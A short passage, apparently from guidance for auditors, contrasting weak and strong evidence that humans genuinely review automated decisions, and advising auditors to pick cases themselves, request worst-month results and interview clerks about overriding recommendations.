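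| Did a person review this decision? | A name on the approval | A log of what she opened, entered and decided before the decision took effect |
| Are two-person checks separate? | Two signatures | A test that the second person can't see the first decision, and how often the two disagree |

The auditor should choose the cases, because a company that picks its own examples will pick favorable ones. The auditor should also ask for the worst month's results and find out what the company changed afterwards. Talking to the clerks helps too. If a clerk can't remember the last time she rejected a recommendation, or mainly remembers the argument that followed, the auditor should examine the rest of the file more closely.
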